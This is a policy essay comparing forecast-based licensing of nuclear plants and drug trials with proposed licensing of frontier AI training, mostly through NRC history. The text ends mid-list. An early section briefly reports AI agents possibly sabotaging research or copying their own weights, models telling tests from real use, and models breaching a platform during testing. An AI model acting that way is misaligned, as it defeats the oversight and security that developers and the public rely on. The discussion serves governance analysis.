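# Licensing on a forecast: construction permits, drug trials, impact statements and frontier AI training

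## What it means to license on a forecast

Under ex ante licensing, an activity may not legally start until an authority has approved it or a waiting period has passed. Nuclear regulators decide on reactors before anyone builds them, and drug regulators decide on trials before any person has taken the drug. Because the authority cannot inspect the finished thing, it relies on a forecast, usually the applicant's, of how the reactor or drug will perform. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed similar licenses for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These proposals face a timing problem because a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists in some form. By then, even before release, a thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or it could reach systems outside its test environment.

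### Training, compute and capability tests

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Developers start with a neural network, a large set of connected calculating units whose connection strengths are numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, and they alternate this work with tests until the model meets their specification. Then they connect it to other software, such as a chat interface or tools for using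 a computer, and release it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase. Compute is attractive to legislators because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, since it must secure the chips and electricity. Belfield concedes that regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it or even released it, so they use compute as a proxy. The proxy is imperfect because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute. Bengio and colleagues also report that recent gains have come increasingly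 from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A forecast that covered only pre-training would miss both of these sources of improvement.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon or find and exploit flaws in software. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards. An official can check a planned training run against a compute figure before it begins, but can check it against a capability threshold only once there is a model to test, and even then the result carries some uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They also report that it has become more common for models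 to distinguish a test from real use. An evaluation removes much of the guesswork about a model, but anyone relying on it must still predict what the model will do outside the test.

### Why a test before release can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares AI models with cars and toys. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, accepts that testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers. An unsold car endangers few people, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

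Theft is the clearest example. A developer stores a trained model's weights in what amounts to a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, treats having that file as equivalent to having trained the model, without the cost. METR points out that a developer can take a public model offline if outsiders misuse it, and can end staff access to an internal model if staff misuse it. But halting a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already produced can still be stolen.

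A test run after internal use has begun also comes too late to prevent earlier misuse by the company's own employees. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already suggested that companies might need to test for dangerous capabilities before deploying models internally, for example as coding assistants for AI researchers. METR also warned that AI agents, systems that pursue goals by using software tools, could sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company, possibly while still in training.

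In January 2025 that last warning rested mostly on argument, but some evidence now exists. *The Missing Half* (2026) reports experiments, mainly on models learning to write code by reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which harmful behavior emerged that neither the objective nor the reward specified. In one set, the researchers instilled background information during pre-training and found that it could influence harmful behavior later in training. Experiments with planted information show that such behavior is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary runs. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

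Tests before release are still useful, and METR calls them likely necessary. It also recommends earlier testing and better forecasts of capability.

### How licensing differs from liability and product approval

Under a liability rule, a company may proceed without permission but must pay for any harm it causes. The rule costs little when the activity proves harmless. It deters less well when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that managers also tend to discount consequences far in the future, so a cost imposed beforehand influences them more, as The Regulatory Review reported.

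Approval of a finished product moves the regulator's decision to just before sale. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take it. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Testing and the power to veto reinforce each other, because a firm will test more if the regulator's standard is stricter than its own.

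*Certified Safe* describes the disaster that led to the FDA's powers. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common antibiotic after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The solvent was a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A toxicity test on the finished liquid would have revealed the danger, so approval before sale was an adequate remedy.

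Regulators license on a forecast when they can't get the decisive evidence without allowing the hazardous activity itself. Only a trial can show how people react to a drug, and evaluators can't test a model until a training run has produced it.

These approaches often operate together. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani study how best to combine experiments before an activity is adopted with learning afterwards, using approval, withdrawal and liability. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that approval regimes coexist with liability in many fields, but they are more doubtful about applying the FDA's method to AI. Drug regulators generally know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistical models for estimating their frequency, whereas the possible harms of frontier AI are unclear. That objection is even stronger for a license to train,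 since the regulator would also lack test results.

### The four parts of a forecast-based license

A license based on a forecast combines the forecast, a decision standard, permission granted in stages, and a correction if results differ from the forecast.

Someone has to make the forecast and base it on evidence. Before a drug's first human trial, the sponsor tests the compound on animals and uses the results to predict its effects in people. Under the AI scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would submit details of the model, a training timeline and estimates of how its capabilities will progress, along with safety and security measures for the regulator to verify.

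One format for such a submission is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Belfield suggests that AI developers might have to submit one before a frontier training run. Most existing work on AI safety cases concerns the later decision to release a model. Feakins and colleagues criticize this work for arguing that a model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behavior. Engineers in older industries, they note, develop the safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are one step in showing that. A safety case for a training run would fit this older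 practice, though before training begins it would have to rely on safeguards, plans and evidence from earlier models.

A decision standard turns a forecast into a yes or a no by setting how safe the activity must be and who must show that it is. Belfield would place that burden on the developer, so a training run should not go ahead unless regulators are satisfied that the risks are low enough. Some laws require a forecast but set no such standard. For example, US law requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must forecast the effects and consider alternatives. This law does not forbid the agency to go ahead with a harmful project, although another statute may.

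Staged permission divides the activity so that each approval covers only as much as the evidence supports. Drug developers first test for basic toxicity, commonly in healthy volunteers, and then study safety and efficacy in patients. Under *Certified Safe*, permission to train would not include permission to release. During monitored training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release and on an experiment to test each one. A hold point is a stage at which work must stop until the authority has accepted specified evidence.

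Correction is the response when results differ from the forecast. The authority may order changes, tighten the conditions or withdraw its approval. A stop rule is more automatic because it specifies in advance which result requires the permit holder to halt and report. Drug regulators can take a medicine off the market, which, as Carpenter and Ezell note, makes the original approval reversible in practice. A regulator that revoked permission to train would still have to order the developer to secure or delete the model's weights.

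Strength in one of the four parts can make up for weakness in another. An authority can accept a rough forecast if the stages are small and it can correct mistakes quickly. If it makes a single irreversible decision, the outcome depends almost entirely on the forecast.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A forecaster can miss a danger by judging an unsafe activity safe enough, or raise a false alarm by predicting harm that would not have occurred. A false alarm stops or delays a harmless activity.

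Suppose 100 applicants propose projects, of which 90 would be harmless and 10 dangerous, and a forecaster sorts the projects into four risk classes. The low class contains 50 harmless projects and 1 dangerous one, the moderate class 25 and 2, the elevated class 10 and 3, and the high class 5 and 4. The forecast is informative because the share of dangerous projects rises from class to class, but every class contains both kinds. The authority must choose which classes to approve.

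| Classes the authority approves | Projects approved | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low only | 51 | 1 | 40 |
| Low and moderate | 78 | 3 | 15 |
| Low, moderate and elevated | 91 | 6 | 5 |

Moving the line reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Relaxing it from "low only" to "low and moderate" spares 25 harmless projects and lets through 2 more dangerous ones, so the stricter line is better only if a missed danger is more than 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Admitting the elevated class as well spares 10 more harmless projects but lets through 3 more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The forecast cannot determine how much worse a missed danger is. That is a judgment about harms and benefits, and a legislature makes it, openly or not, whenever it writes a decision standard.

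Wrongly approving a project is also easier to notice than wrongly refusing one. A missed danger may end in an accident with victims and an inquiry, but a refused project leaves no proof that it would have been harmless. An authority that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to grow stricter. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" in AI policy as a whole, which is that acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

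In the example, if a missed danger is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the authority does best to refuse all 100 projects, because even the low class contains a dangerous one. A forecast that separated harmless projects from dangerous ones more cleanly would ease the conflict. Staged permission can also help, provided that the early stages are safe enough to yield evidence before serious harm is possible. AI training may not meet that condition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. It defines frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they could have, since many precautions must apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through training, to find out how unpredictable the progress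 is. A regulator could stop a run at a checkpoint in time only if the dangerous ability showed up there before it was strong enough to do damage.

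## Nuclear construction permits and the approval of unfinished designs

A nuclear plant with no fuel in it cannot cause a reactor accident, however poor its design. US law therefore separates permission to build a plant from permission to run it. A construction permit lets a company build from a preliminary design. To run the reactor, the company also needs an operating license, which depends on the final design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a body of five commissioners with a large technical staff, decides on both. Between the two decisions, the company pays for most of the plant with no guarantee that it will be allowed to run it.

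In 1989 the NRC added a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The two-step process is still available, and developers of new reactor types have recently chosen it.

### The two steps in order

Developers often contact the regulator before they apply. They can submit "topical reports" on single issues, such as a plan for qualifying a new fuel (Lutz and White, *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 2024). The NRC makes formal safety findings on these reports, and developers can cite them later.

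The application for a construction permit contains a preliminary safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a safety analysis report contains the reactor's design, its design criteria and data on the site, and analyzes hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. At this stage the design is incomplete, and the report is the applicant's forecast for it.

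NRC staff check that the application contains enough information to review. They then examine the site's population, geology, weather and water, the plant's expected response to accidents, the company's qualifications and its emergency plans. They publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation and prepare an environmental impact statement.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of technical experts independent of the staff, also reviews the application and reports to the Commission by letter. The Commission does not have to follow its advice.

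The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. Anyone whose interests the plant might affect can ask to join as a full party. In an uncontested case, the commissioners may conduct the hearing themselves, largely on paper. They check whether the staff's review was complete and whether logic and fact support its findings, but they do not repeat the analysis. The NRC's *Unofficial Redline Rule Language for the Final Rule* (2026) shows that the agency has since loosened this procedure, so that several of the presiding officer's duties apply only in contested hearings.

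If the Commission grants the permit, construction begins under NRC oversight. The company later applies for the operating license and submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review the project again. The NRC holds a hearing at this step only if someone whose interests are affected requests one.

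### The findings that 10 CFR 50.35 requires

The rule for approving an unfinished design is section 50.35 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the Commission may issue a construction permit on incomplete technical information if it makes four findings:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
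2. The applicant will supply the missing technical information in the final safety analysis report, and that information can reasonably wait until then.
3. The applicant has described any safety features that still need research and development, and will carry out a program reasonably designed to resolve the questions about them.
4. There is reasonable assurance that those questions will have satisfactory answers by the latest date given for completing construction, and that the plant can be built and operated at that site without undue risk to the public.

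The second finding covers information that is missing only because engineers have not yet done the detailed design, and that the applicant can supply by ordinary work. The third covers cases where nobody yet knows whether a component will perform as intended. The applicant then has to name the component, state the open question and describe the experiments or analysis that should answer it. The Commission judges whether the answer is likely to arrive in time and to be satisfactory, so it is making a forecast about the research as well as one about the plant.

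The regulation attaches no probability to "reasonable assurance", so the strictness of the standard depends on the Commission's judgment. The Commission may require periodic progress reports on the research, but the regulation does not require the company to halt construction if an experiment fails. The safeguard is the operating license, which the Commission cannot issue until it has the complete final report and has found reasonable assurance that operating the final design will not endanger public health and safety.

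A construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant requests that approval and the permit includes it. The applicant can make the request in the original application or later, by seeking to amend the permit. An applicant that never asks has more freedom to change the design, but the whole design remains open to challenge when it applies for an operating license.

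### The dispute over Fermi 1

The legal basis for this arrangement comes from a dispute over one of the first commercial fast reactors. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company sought to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 from central Toledo. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a reactor that uses high-speed neutrons to produce new fuel as it runs, and it was cooled by liquid sodium. An experimental fast reactor in Idaho had partially melted down in 1955.

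The advisory committee told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, that it had too little information to assure the AEC that the reactor could operate at that site without endangering the public. The committee had no calculation showing the design to be unsafe. It was doubtful partly because it thought the necessary experiments would probably not be finished in time unless the AEC expanded and accelerated its fast-reactor program. The AEC granted the permit anyway. In 1957 Congress gave the committee a statutory role and required it to make its reports on license applications public.

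Several labor unions intervened, arguing that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property. The AEC reaffirmed the permit in 1959 after formal hearings, but a federal appeals court then set it aside, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, read the Atomic Energy Act as creating a step-by-step procedure in which a company obtains a permit, builds the reactor, and then asks for a license to operate it. The AEC would have to make a positive finding that the reactor would adequately protect the public before allowing it to operate. To permit construction, it needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could be built and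 run at that location without undue risk. The majority also held that the AEC did not have to show "compelling reasons" for allowing a reactor near a large population.

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, argued in dissent that the Act required the safety finding before construction. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would favor it over the public, because the company would want to rescue its investment and no agency would want the blame for an expensive plant that could not run.

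The majority answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. This means the company would lose its money if the license were refused, but it does not address Douglas's concern that officials would find it harder to refuse.

Current NRC rules partly address this problem. A company may get a limited authorization to start certain work before it has a construction permit, but it does so entirely at its own risk, and the environmental impact statement for the permit may not consider what it has already spent. Still, no rule can ensure that officials ignore a half-built plant. The provision also covers only spending before the construction permit, whereas Douglas was concerned with the much larger sums spent afterward.

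### The 1966 accident

Fermi 1 began operating at low power in 1963, after the AEC reviewed the final design. On October 5, 1966, as operators were raising its power, a zirconium plate that had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. The accident injured nobody and released no significant radiation outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

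The accident is weak evidence about the forecast that the Court had allowed, which was that a reactor of this general type could operate near Detroit without undue risk to the public. The public came to no harm in 1966, but one accident that ends well is little evidence of how often such accidents would end badly. Melting fuel was also among the dangers that had worried specialists in 1956, but the immediate cause was a detail of the finished reactor. By most accounts, designers added the plate late to protect the vessel floor if the core ever melted. A review of the preliminary design could hardly have caught a fault in a part that had not yet been added. The review of the final design was meant to catch the fault, but it did not.

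The history does not show whether Douglas's argument was right either. The AEC approved operation, as he had feared, but it might have done so even if nobody had spent money on the plant.

### Construction permits under Part 53

Section 50.35 is in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Congress directed the NRC to create another licensing route for advanced reactors. The resulting Part 53 keeps the construction permit. Its rules on the contents of a permit application appear in *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations.

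Apart from stated exceptions, an applicant under Part 53 must supply design information equivalent to that for a standard design certification, the NRC's approval of a design for use at many sites. One exception allows some aspects of the design to remain preliminary. Where a feature is undeveloped or unproven, the applicant must provide a plan for further analysis, research, testing or operating experience. The plan must give "reasonable confidence" that the required demonstration will be available for the operating license application.

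Part 53 uses the same method as section 50.35 but sets a different deadline. Part 50 requires reasonable assurance that open questions will be answered by the latest date for completing construction. Under Part 53, the company must plan to have the evidence ready when it applies for an operating license, which it may do while still building. This could reveal a failed experiment when the company has spent less on the plant.

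### What the Kemmerer permit left open

The NRC is issuing construction permits again after a long gap. In November 2026 it issued one for four gas-cooled reactors in Texas and counted it as its third advanced-reactor construction permit of the year (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). On March 9, 2026, it had issued one for Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled fast reactor like Fermi 1. A subsidiary of the plant's developer, TerraPower, holds that permit.

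The reactor will heat sodium, which will pass its heat to molten salt. The salt will flow to storage tanks in a separate part of the site, where it will make steam for a turbine. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) notes that earlier reactors have demonstrated most of the main features individually, but no single plant has combined them all. That record gives the forecast a firmer basis than the forecast for Fermi 1 had in 1956, though it helps least with the link between sodium and salt, which is unique to this design.

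The staff paper lists seven research items, including the performance of the air-cooling system, the grapple that moves fuel inside the vessel, the structure that restrains the core, and protective coatings. The table shows the main matters the NRC left for later.

| Open matter | What remains to be established | How the NRC will follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium-salt heat exchangers | That the design prevents any substantial reaction between the two liquids | Annual research reports |
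| Structural materials | That parts important to safety will last in service | Annual reports, and a full assessment of how they could degrade by the end of 2026 |
| Bedrock | That it has no fractures or other conditions that could affect the plant | Geologic mapping of the excavations |
| Sodium fires | The final systems for detecting and fighting them | Review of the final design |
| Earthquakes, internal fires, floods and high winds | How much they add to the risk of an accident | Final risk assessment with the operating license application |

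The sodium-salt heat exchangers show how unfinished a design can be under section 50.35. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* authorizing the permit calls possible reactions there one of the greatest areas of uncertainty about the plant's hazards. The exchangers were still at the conceptual stage when the company applied. TerraPower intends to design them so that sodium and salt cannot react, or to show that any credible failure would bring only negligible amounts into contact. The commissioners accepted that plan, along with a requirement to report on the research each year. The reports should reveal problems early and help the staff decide which construction work to inspect most closely.

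The staff had no completed risk assessment for earthquakes, so they examined what would happen if several components failed together and estimated the radiation doses with no mitigation. After this review, the company revised its seismic classification and treatment of equipment. The estimate made the decision depend less on how likely each failure was, which nobody could yet calculate.

Some of the other findings had weaker support. The staff paper cites the company's own expectation that every research item would be complete before construction ends, in February 2031 at the latest. The staff had evaluated the research program separately in their safety evaluation, but the timetable came from the company. The staff also found that the preliminary design included an adequate safety margin, while the advisory committee listed "quantification of safety margins" among the matters needing special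 attention at the operating license stage. The committee still supported the permit, unlike its predecessor in 1956, and nobody petitioned to intervene.

The permit carries six conditions, including the reports and the geologic mapping. The staff describe them as confirmatory, meaning that the NRC did not need to evaluate the results before making its findings. The company and the staff agree that they would consider amending the permit if a design change during construction had a consequential effect on the main design criteria or lowered the safety classification of equipment. The commissioners stated that their decision did not approve the design.

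TerraPower had started building the plant by April 24, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The company does not yet have permission to operate the plant. A spokesperson told WyoFile, in a report carried by News From The States, that TerraPower would apply for the operating license in 2027 or early 2028, so the second review would come well before the permit's deadline for completing construction.

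## What happened when reactors did not match their permits

Between 1968 and 1973 the AEC issued construction permits for Diablo Canyon in California, Zimmer in Ohio, Midland in Michigan and Shoreham in New York. None of the four matched its forecast. Diablo Canyon turned out to be near an active earthquake fault. The builders of Zimmer and Midland could not show that their work was sound, and the county around Shoreham refused to help plan an evacuation. The table gives costs up to early 1984, except for Diablo Canyon, whose figure is from 1986.

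| Plant | Where the forecast failed | How complete | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon | An offshore fault, then an error in the earthquake design | Unit 1 essentially finished | $5.3 billion | Full-power license in 1984 |
| Zimmer | Quality of construction | 97% | $1.7 billion, against a first estimate of $240 million | Owners converted it to coal |
| Midland | Quality of construction | 85% | $3.4 billion, against $267 million | Owners abandoned it in 1984 |
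| Shoreham | Emergency planning and local consent | Nearly finished | At least $4 billion, against $241 million | Licensed in 1989, never in commercial operation |

### The fault near Diablo Canyon

Federal authorities approved construction at Diablo Canyon because its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), said there were no active faults within 18.6 miles, according to Utility Dive. The Hosgri Fault lies within three miles of the site. It was discovered about four years after construction began, during offshore oil exploration, according to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984).

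The Joint Intervenors, the groups opposing the license, said in a brief that two Shell geologists had found the fault earlier, in the late 1960s. They said Shell kept the data confidential until January 1971, and the regulator's staff learned of the fault from a PG&E report in July 1973. If they were right, evidence against the forecast existed around the time the permits were issued, but it belonged to Shell, which had no part in the licensing.

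Opponents asked the AEC to halt construction until it understood what the fault meant for the plant. The AEC let work continue but ordered an extensive re-examination of the earthquake design. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diablo Canyon Seismic Design Evaluation*, the fault delayed the staff's review of the operating license by about two years, and by then construction of the first unit was essentially complete. An NRC appeal board approved the earthquake design in June 1981.

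In September 1981 the NRC issued a license to load fuel and test the first reactor at up to 5% of its power. Within a week, while answering an NRC request for information, PG&E found that its engineers had used reversed blueprints to design supports for equipment and piping. More errors were then found. The NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) traced them to weak control over the design information that passed between PG&E and an outside engineering firm. The commissioners said they would not have issued the license had they known about the errors. Their staff had just found the plant in compliance, so the second review had missed the design fault, as it had at Fermi 1.

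The NRC made PG&E pay for an independent check of the design. The check and the modifications took more than 2 million hours of professional work and ended in October 1983. The NRC approved full-power operation in August 1984, and the court let the license take effect at the end of October. The plant had cost $5.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds NRC on Diablo Canyon Plant* (1986).

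Whether the NRC held PG&E to the original standard is still in dispute. In testimony to the Senate, the Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), an advocacy group, said that the agency had relaxed its rules and reduced safety margins after each new discovery, and had granted an exception for the Hosgri Fault on the assurance that other active faults nearby were essentially impossible. Geologists later found several, including the Shoreline Fault in 2008, which runs within 2,000 feet of the reactors. However, the operating license required PG&E to restudy the earthquake risk, and in 1991 the NRC concluded from that study that the plant could withstand an earthquake on the Hosgri Fault, as the Los Angeles Times' *Law & Regulation* (1991) reported. That conclusion supports the design against the Hosgri Fault, but not the earlier assurance about other faults.

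### Construction quality at Zimmer and Midland

Cincinnati Gas & Electric received its construction permit for the Zimmer reactor in 1972. In early 1981 the NRC investigated allegations from present and former workers and from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The NRC found that the company had broken 12 of the 18 federal criteria for quality assurance, the checks and records that give confidence that each part of a plant will work. Inspectors had been harassed, and some records were false. The company paid a $200,000 penalty and agreed to re-examine what it had built.

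According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982), by September 30, 1982, the company's re-examination records listed about 4,200 departures from requirements, and the company had decided what to do about some 800 of them. Workers were redoing about 70% of the structural welds before the reviews were complete, so they risked laying new metal over bad metal. About 100 welders had to requalify. In November 1982 the commissioners stopped all safety-related construction, calling the plant "of indeterminate quality". The phrase meant that nobody could show Zimmer would be safe, though the NRC had not found that it would be dangerous.

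Zimmer was originally estimated to cost $240 million, according to Power Magazine. The engineering company Bechtel later revised the total to $3.1 billion, according to *Electric Light & Power*'s report *Zimmer cancellation looms; CG and E mulls its options*. By January 1984 the owners had spent $1.7 billion and faced another $1.8 billion to meet NRC standards, or $1.7 billion to convert the plant to burn coal, according to *Zimmer conversion is one of a kind*. On January 21 they announced that they were ending nuclear work. Cincinnati Gas & Electric then asked the NRC to close the licensing case in its *Motion for Withdrawal of Application*.

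Midland failed in a similar way. Its builders had compacted the soil poorly, and in 1978 they noticed that the building for the emergency diesel generators was sinking too far. By early 1984 the project was 85% complete and nine years late, and Consumers Power was paying $1 million a day in interest (Stoler, *Pulling the Nuclear Plug*, Time). The company stopped work that July and later turned part of the site into a gas-fired plant.

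### Shoreham and the consent of its neighbors

The AEC issued a construction permit for the Shoreham reactor, on the north shore of Long Island, in 1973. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require a workable plan for protecting people within about ten miles of a reactor before licensing it for full power. Such plans normally depend on local police, schools and bus drivers. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could evacuate the area safely and declined to take part, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The AEC had issued the permit on the unstated assumption that local authorities would cooperate.

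The Long Island Lighting Company could repair Shoreham's other problems, such as defective diesel generators, but it could not get the county government's consent. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let it judge an emergency plan written by the utility alone, on the presumption that officials would respond in a real emergency. In early 1989 the company agreed to a settlement that raised its electricity rates and transferred the reactor to New York State for one dollar. The NRC issued a full-power license that April, when the plant had no prospect of using it. A state authority later dismantled Shoreham, which had run only in low-power tests.

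The same rule change helped the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Massachusetts, part of which lay within the emergency planning zone, had also refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC licensed the plant in 1990, and it still operates.

### The NRC's own explanation

Congress wanted to know why construction had gone so badly, and the NRC staff responded in 1984 with a study, NUREG-1055. In *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, Altman, Ankrum and Brach compared six projects, reviewed the agency's own methods, and concluded that the root cause was poor management. Some utilities lacked a system for controlling the whole project, and quality assurance failed as a result. Several were building their first nuclear plant, and their experience with coal and oil plants had made them overconfident. Poor workmanship contributed, but the study attributed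 it to missing tools, late designs, constant changes and pressure to produce.

The NRC had contributed by granting permits to companies that were not ready. It had examined the proposed reactor closely but had hardly looked at the company that would build it. This left a gap in the forecast, because a plant's safety depends on whether the company can build what it has described.

The study also gave reasons why the agency noticed the problems so late. Before the NRC stationed resident inspectors at the sites, its inspectors visited only sporadically and concentrated on paperwork. The agency was slow to recognize from scattered findings that a project was failing. It also acted less readily on construction problems than on operating ones, because an unfinished plant posed no immediate threat to the public. Staff assumed that tests before the operating license would reveal any defects.

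Altman and colleagues argued that more detailed design rules would not have reduced the problems at any of the five troubled projects they discussed. They favored completing more of the design before construction starts. They also proposed that new permit holders prove their competence again about every two years in audits by independent inspectors, with suspension possible after repeated failures. The forecast behind such a permit would include the builder's ability, which the audits would keep testing.

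The study is useful evidence, but it covered a few projects whose outcomes the staff already knew, and it did not measure how much the defects reduced safety. Nobody can therefore say whether stopping Zimmer prevented an accident.

### Did the money already spent decide the outcome?

A cost is sunk when no later decision can recover it. Sunk costs should not affect the choice between finishing a plant and abandoning it, but Justice Douglas warned in 1961 that they would influence officials' decisions. If he was right, regulators would have let nearly complete plants run despite serious defects.

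A large investment in a plant did not guarantee approval. The NRC halted Zimmer when the plant was almost finished and suspended Diablo Canyon's license just before fuel loading. In January 1984 one of its licensing boards denied a license to Byron, a nearly completed plant in Illinois that had cost $3.7 billion, because the board had no confidence in the quality controls on some of the work.

Yet the NRC did not issue a final refusal for any of these plants. Commonwealth Edison, Byron's owner, supplied more evidence and got its license later in 1984. The owners of Zimmer and Midland gave up before the NRC had to decide. The NRC licensed Shoreham, but the state and the company closed it by agreement. The agency usually demanded repairs and more proof, and left the owner to decide whether the plant was still worth finishing. This approach is defensible, since a repaired plant may be safe.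 It also meant that the commissioners did not have to refuse a license, which Douglas thought they would avoid doing.

Pressure is easier to see in two other cases. The AEC let PG&E keep building after it learned of the Hosgri Fault, when stopping would have been much cheaper than in 1981. The NRC changed its emergency-planning rule when Shoreham and Seabrook were finished and two state governments were holding up their licenses by refusing to take part in emergency planning. The NRC argued on safety grounds that officials would respond in a real accident, but the finished plants gave it a reason to look for such an argument. Neither case proves that the money already spent decided the outcome, because nobody knows how the regulators would have handled the same fault or the same refusal before anything had been built.

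NUREG-1055 also points to a cause that Douglas did not mention. An unfueled plant is harmless, so at each stage the NRC could reasonably wait to act. Commissioner Thomas Roberts made this argument when he dissented from the suspension at Diablo Canyon. He said the public faced minimal risk because PG&E had promised in writing not to load fuel. He was right about the immediate danger, but an agency that reasons this way throughout construction will let defects accumulate until they are very expensive to correct.

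The Supreme Court had answered Douglas that companies built at their own risk, but in practice they shared that risk with their customers. Stoler reported in 1984 that the owner of Marble Hill, an Indiana plant abandoned half-finished after $2.5 billion had been spent, was asking to recover part of its loss through higher charges. Long Island Lighting's shareholders also lost money, as its stock fell from $17 to $10.13 in a year. After the settlement, its customers kept paying for Shoreham in their bills. A company that can pass on some of its losses has less reason to make sure, before it starts, that its design is sound and that it is competent to build it.

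### The combined license of 1989 and 1992

Altman and colleagues had observed that neither the public nor the utilities gained from leaving an expensive plant's acceptability uncertain until it was complete. Part 52, the NRC's 1989 rule on combined licenses, reduced that uncertainty by letting a company run a finished plant that passes the tests named in its license. According to the preamble in the Federal Register, the rule's main aims were standard designs and the early resolution of safety and environmental questions. Some commenters accused the NRC of promoting the industry and shutting out citizens, while others blamed the old licensing process for the collapse of nuclear construction. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and in 1992 Congress wrote its main features into the Atomic Energy Act.

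With a combined license, the Commission doesn't have to forecast as much about the design, because the application must contain a final safety analysis report detailed enough to settle every safety question the Commission has to resolve before licensing. The Commission still has to forecast that the company will build and run the plant as described. The license includes inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) to check that forecast. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Combined Licenses*, these must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to its license and to the law.

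The separation of electrical cables shows how a criterion works. A reactor has several independent sets of safety cables so that one fire cannot disable them all, and builders must keep the sets apart or put barriers between them. At Zimmer they had often failed to do so. A combined license can fix the check before anyone lays a cable:

1. The license names the inspection of the installed cable routes and the separation they must show.
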